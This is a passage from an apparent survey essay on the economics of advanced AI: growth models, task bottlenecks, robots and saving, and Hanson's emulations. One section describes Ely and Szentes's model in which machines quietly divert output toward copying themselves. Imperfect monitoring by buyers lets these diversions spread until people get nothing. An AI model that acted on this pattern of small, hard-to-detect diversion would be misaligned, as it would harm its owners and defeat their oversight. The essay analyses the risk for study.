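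Land and energy could also run short. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation is slow, and fall to the return on capital after 25. Automating research has the opposite effect, because better technology raises the return on capital and wages along with it. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, so they can't say which would be larger.

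Erdil and Besiroglu think resource limits exist but are far off. The sunlight reaching the earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover less than 2% of habitable land. If these limits allow a hundredfold increase in output, growth of 30% a year could continue for about 18 years.

### Tasks that hold growth back

Many economists think bottlenecks in production will matter much sooner. If tasks are complements, a task that is hard to automate limits output no matter how cheap the others become. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix extremely quickly but need a person to choose which matrix to invert.

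Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities and all other resources moved to the remaining ones. If people still do a share f of tasks and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks people still do | Largest rise in output if σ = 0.5 | Largest rise if σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.04 times | 1.03 times |
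| 90% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times |
| 1% | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |

Optimists and pessimists can both cite this table. Unlimited success in the first tenth of tasks adds only about a fifth to output. Going from half of all tasks to 90% multiplies output by 25 if the elasticity is 0.5. Even then, the growth rate depends on how long this takes. A hundredfold rise over ten years means growth of 58% a year, but over 40 years only 12%.

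Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a model of this kind to measure past automation and simulate the future. They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same task. Automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

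In their simulations, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite in about 2060. This happens only when machines take over the last tasks holding output back.

Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that these dates are provisional. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces an earlier abstract, in which AI raises output by just 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The March version omits these figures. The measurements also rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms automated each year, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

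Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to economists taking these bottlenecks more seriously than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), disagrees with Jones mainly about how much growth is constrained. Growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because automation will happen sooner.

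The choice of elasticity matters as much as the timing. Korinek and Suh prove that output can become infinite in finite time before machines can do everything, but they assume an elasticity of exactly one. In that case, with r at 0.32, growth explodes once machines do about three-quarters of the tasks in both production and research. With an elasticity below one, machines must do almost all the tasks before growth explodes. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.9, which favours Jones and Tonetti. But those estimates are based on machines that could each do only a few tasks. A machine that can learn new tasks might remove bottlenecks much faster than past machines did.

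Restrepo's model avoids an explosion in a different way, because computing power grows at a rate that output doesn't affect. If machines also do research, output grows 1 + r times as fast as computing power, so 30% growth in computing power gives steady output growth of about 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu let people invest extra output in more machines, which restores the feedback from output to computing power.

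By 2026, economists had many models in which labour that can be accumulated like capital produces very fast growth, but they had not observed such growth. The remaining dispute is mostly about how soon machines will be able to do the hardest tasks, which economists can't settle with growth theory.

### Robots that run out of savers

Moravec worried that robot industries would leave people without money to buy their products, and that warehouses would fill with unsold goods. Goods don't go unsold in the growth models above, because prices adjust until everything sells. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff described a different kind of economic damage from robots in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012). In their model, smart machines replace young, unskilled workers and complement older, skilled ones. Lower pay leaves the young with less to save or spend on training, so the next generation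 starts work with less capital and fewer skills.

A simplified example shows how this works. People earn wages when young, save a fixed share of them and live on the savings in old age. Those savings are the economy's only capital, which wears out within a generation. Production follows the Cobb-Douglas formula with the usual exponents. Then someone invents robots that could do as much work as the whole human workforce if all capital took that form:

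| Generation | Capital | Output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robots | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| First with robots | 100 | 109 | 54 |
| Second and later | 78 | 96 | 54 |

The first generation turns 40% of its capital into robots, because robots earn more than ordinary equipment. Output rises by 9%, and the old, who own the capital, do very well. The young earn 22% less and therefore save 22% less. From the next generation on, output is lower than it was before robots existed.

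Later generations are not necessarily worse off, because their smaller savings earn a higher return. In the example, people who save half their wages gain slightly overall, while those who save only a third, because they care more about the present, lose about 5%. This fits a finding in *Robots Are Us*, in which Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues developed the idea in a fuller model in 2015. In Nordhaus's summary, robots are more likely to harm young workers and future generations when saving is low, when traditional capital complements labour, and when consumers readily switch between goods that need much automation and goods that need little.

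Sachs and Kotlikoff reach a conclusion similar to Moravec's through a different mechanism. In his account, people can't afford goods that already exist, whereas in theirs all goods are sold, but a poorer younger generation leaves the economy with less capital to produce goods in future. As a remedy, Moravec wanted to extend old-age pensions to ever younger people, while Sachs and Kotlikoff wanted to transfer some of the gains from the old to the young, who would save part of them.

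The result depends on owners spending everything before they die. If the old left their robots to their children, or if companies reinvested their profits, capital would not shrink. Korinek and Suh assume households plan for an unlimited future, and in their model the same technology leads to growth of 18% a year. Real owners probably fall between these extremes. Much of the world's capital belongs to rich families and companies that reinvest a great deal, so a permanent fall in output seems less likely than a permanent fall in labour's share.

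### Selection among machines

In a 1994 essay, Hanson argued that competition would favour uploads willing to work for little. He expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of brain emulations in detail. Most of the emulations are copies of a few very productive people and earn wages near subsistence. The book applies standard economics to this world but doesn't formally model how selection changes what the copies want.

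*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) gives a formal model of selection among machines, though the machines receive no wages. Each machine uses electricity, which is in fixed supply, to produce output. Its software divides that output between new machines and goods for people. The new machines run the same software, apart from occasional small errors. Software that builds slightly too many new machines therefore becomes more common, as a gene does if it leaves more descendants.

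If buyers can see exactly what a machine's software will do, they will pay little for one that makes too many machines and too few goods. Firms stop using such machines, which then disappear. Hanson used similar reasoning in his essay about uploads that cared only about making more copies.

Ely and Szentes prove that this protection fails if buyers can judge machines only by imperfect signs of their performance, however accurate those signs are. A machine that diverts slightly more output to copies gains an advantage in proportion to the diversion. The penalty shrinks much faster as the diversion gets smaller, because buyers are less likely to notice it and have less reason to mind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the advantage equals the share of output diverted and the penalty is ten times its square:

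| Extra output diverted | Advantage in growth | Market penalty | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | +0.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | +2.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | −20% |

The market stops only large diversions. Even if monitoring improved a hundredfold, diversions of less than 0.1% would still spread, and once those had become normal, slightly larger ones could spread too. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

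Ely and Szentes's model contradicts an assumption behind Hanson's optimism about wealth. In Hanson's essay, selection lowers wages, but capital owners grow rich because the surviving uploads serve their customers well. In the model, selection gradually stops machines from serving customers at all, so owning them eventually provides nothing to consume.

The proof shows where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there, and an advantage of 0.1% per generation would need hundreds of generations to matter. It also leaves out owners who test machines together, recall faulty versions or restore earlier ones. Software copies can be identical to the original, which removes the usual source of mutations. The danger is more plausible when AI systems design or train their successors, since each successor differs from the last and nobody can fully inspect it.

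Ely and Szentes discuss Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world's resources into paperclips, but their review of earlier work doesn't mention Hanson. They seem to have come to the question through the theory of evolution in markets. Their model is the closest formal version of Hanson's argument, but it omits the feature he cared about most, the lowest income a mind will accept.

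### Claims that still lack an accepted model

No standard growth model calculates the value that Good described as uncertain in sign. The wage and growth models above measure a technology by the output or consumption it adds, and most of them don't include the possibility that people lose everything. In Ely and Szentes's model, people are certain to lose everything, so there is no uncertain outcome to value.

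The nearest work is by Charles Jones, whose *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) lists two of his papers on the subject, one weighing growth against existential risk and one on how much to spend to reduce that risk. Good calculated what people should pay for a small chance of building the machine, whereas Jones asks what they should pay to make disaster less likely. Both calculations need a probability that cannot be estimated from growth data, and a way to compare extinction with being richer. If the comparison counts people who might live in the distant future, as Good's megakeynes did, it depends mainly on ethics.

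Moravec's political claim has no accepted model either. Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of computing power, and Korinek and Suh consider a government that limits automation to raise wages. In both cases the government adopts the policy, but neither model explains why voters whose labour nobody needs would keep enough power to make it do so.
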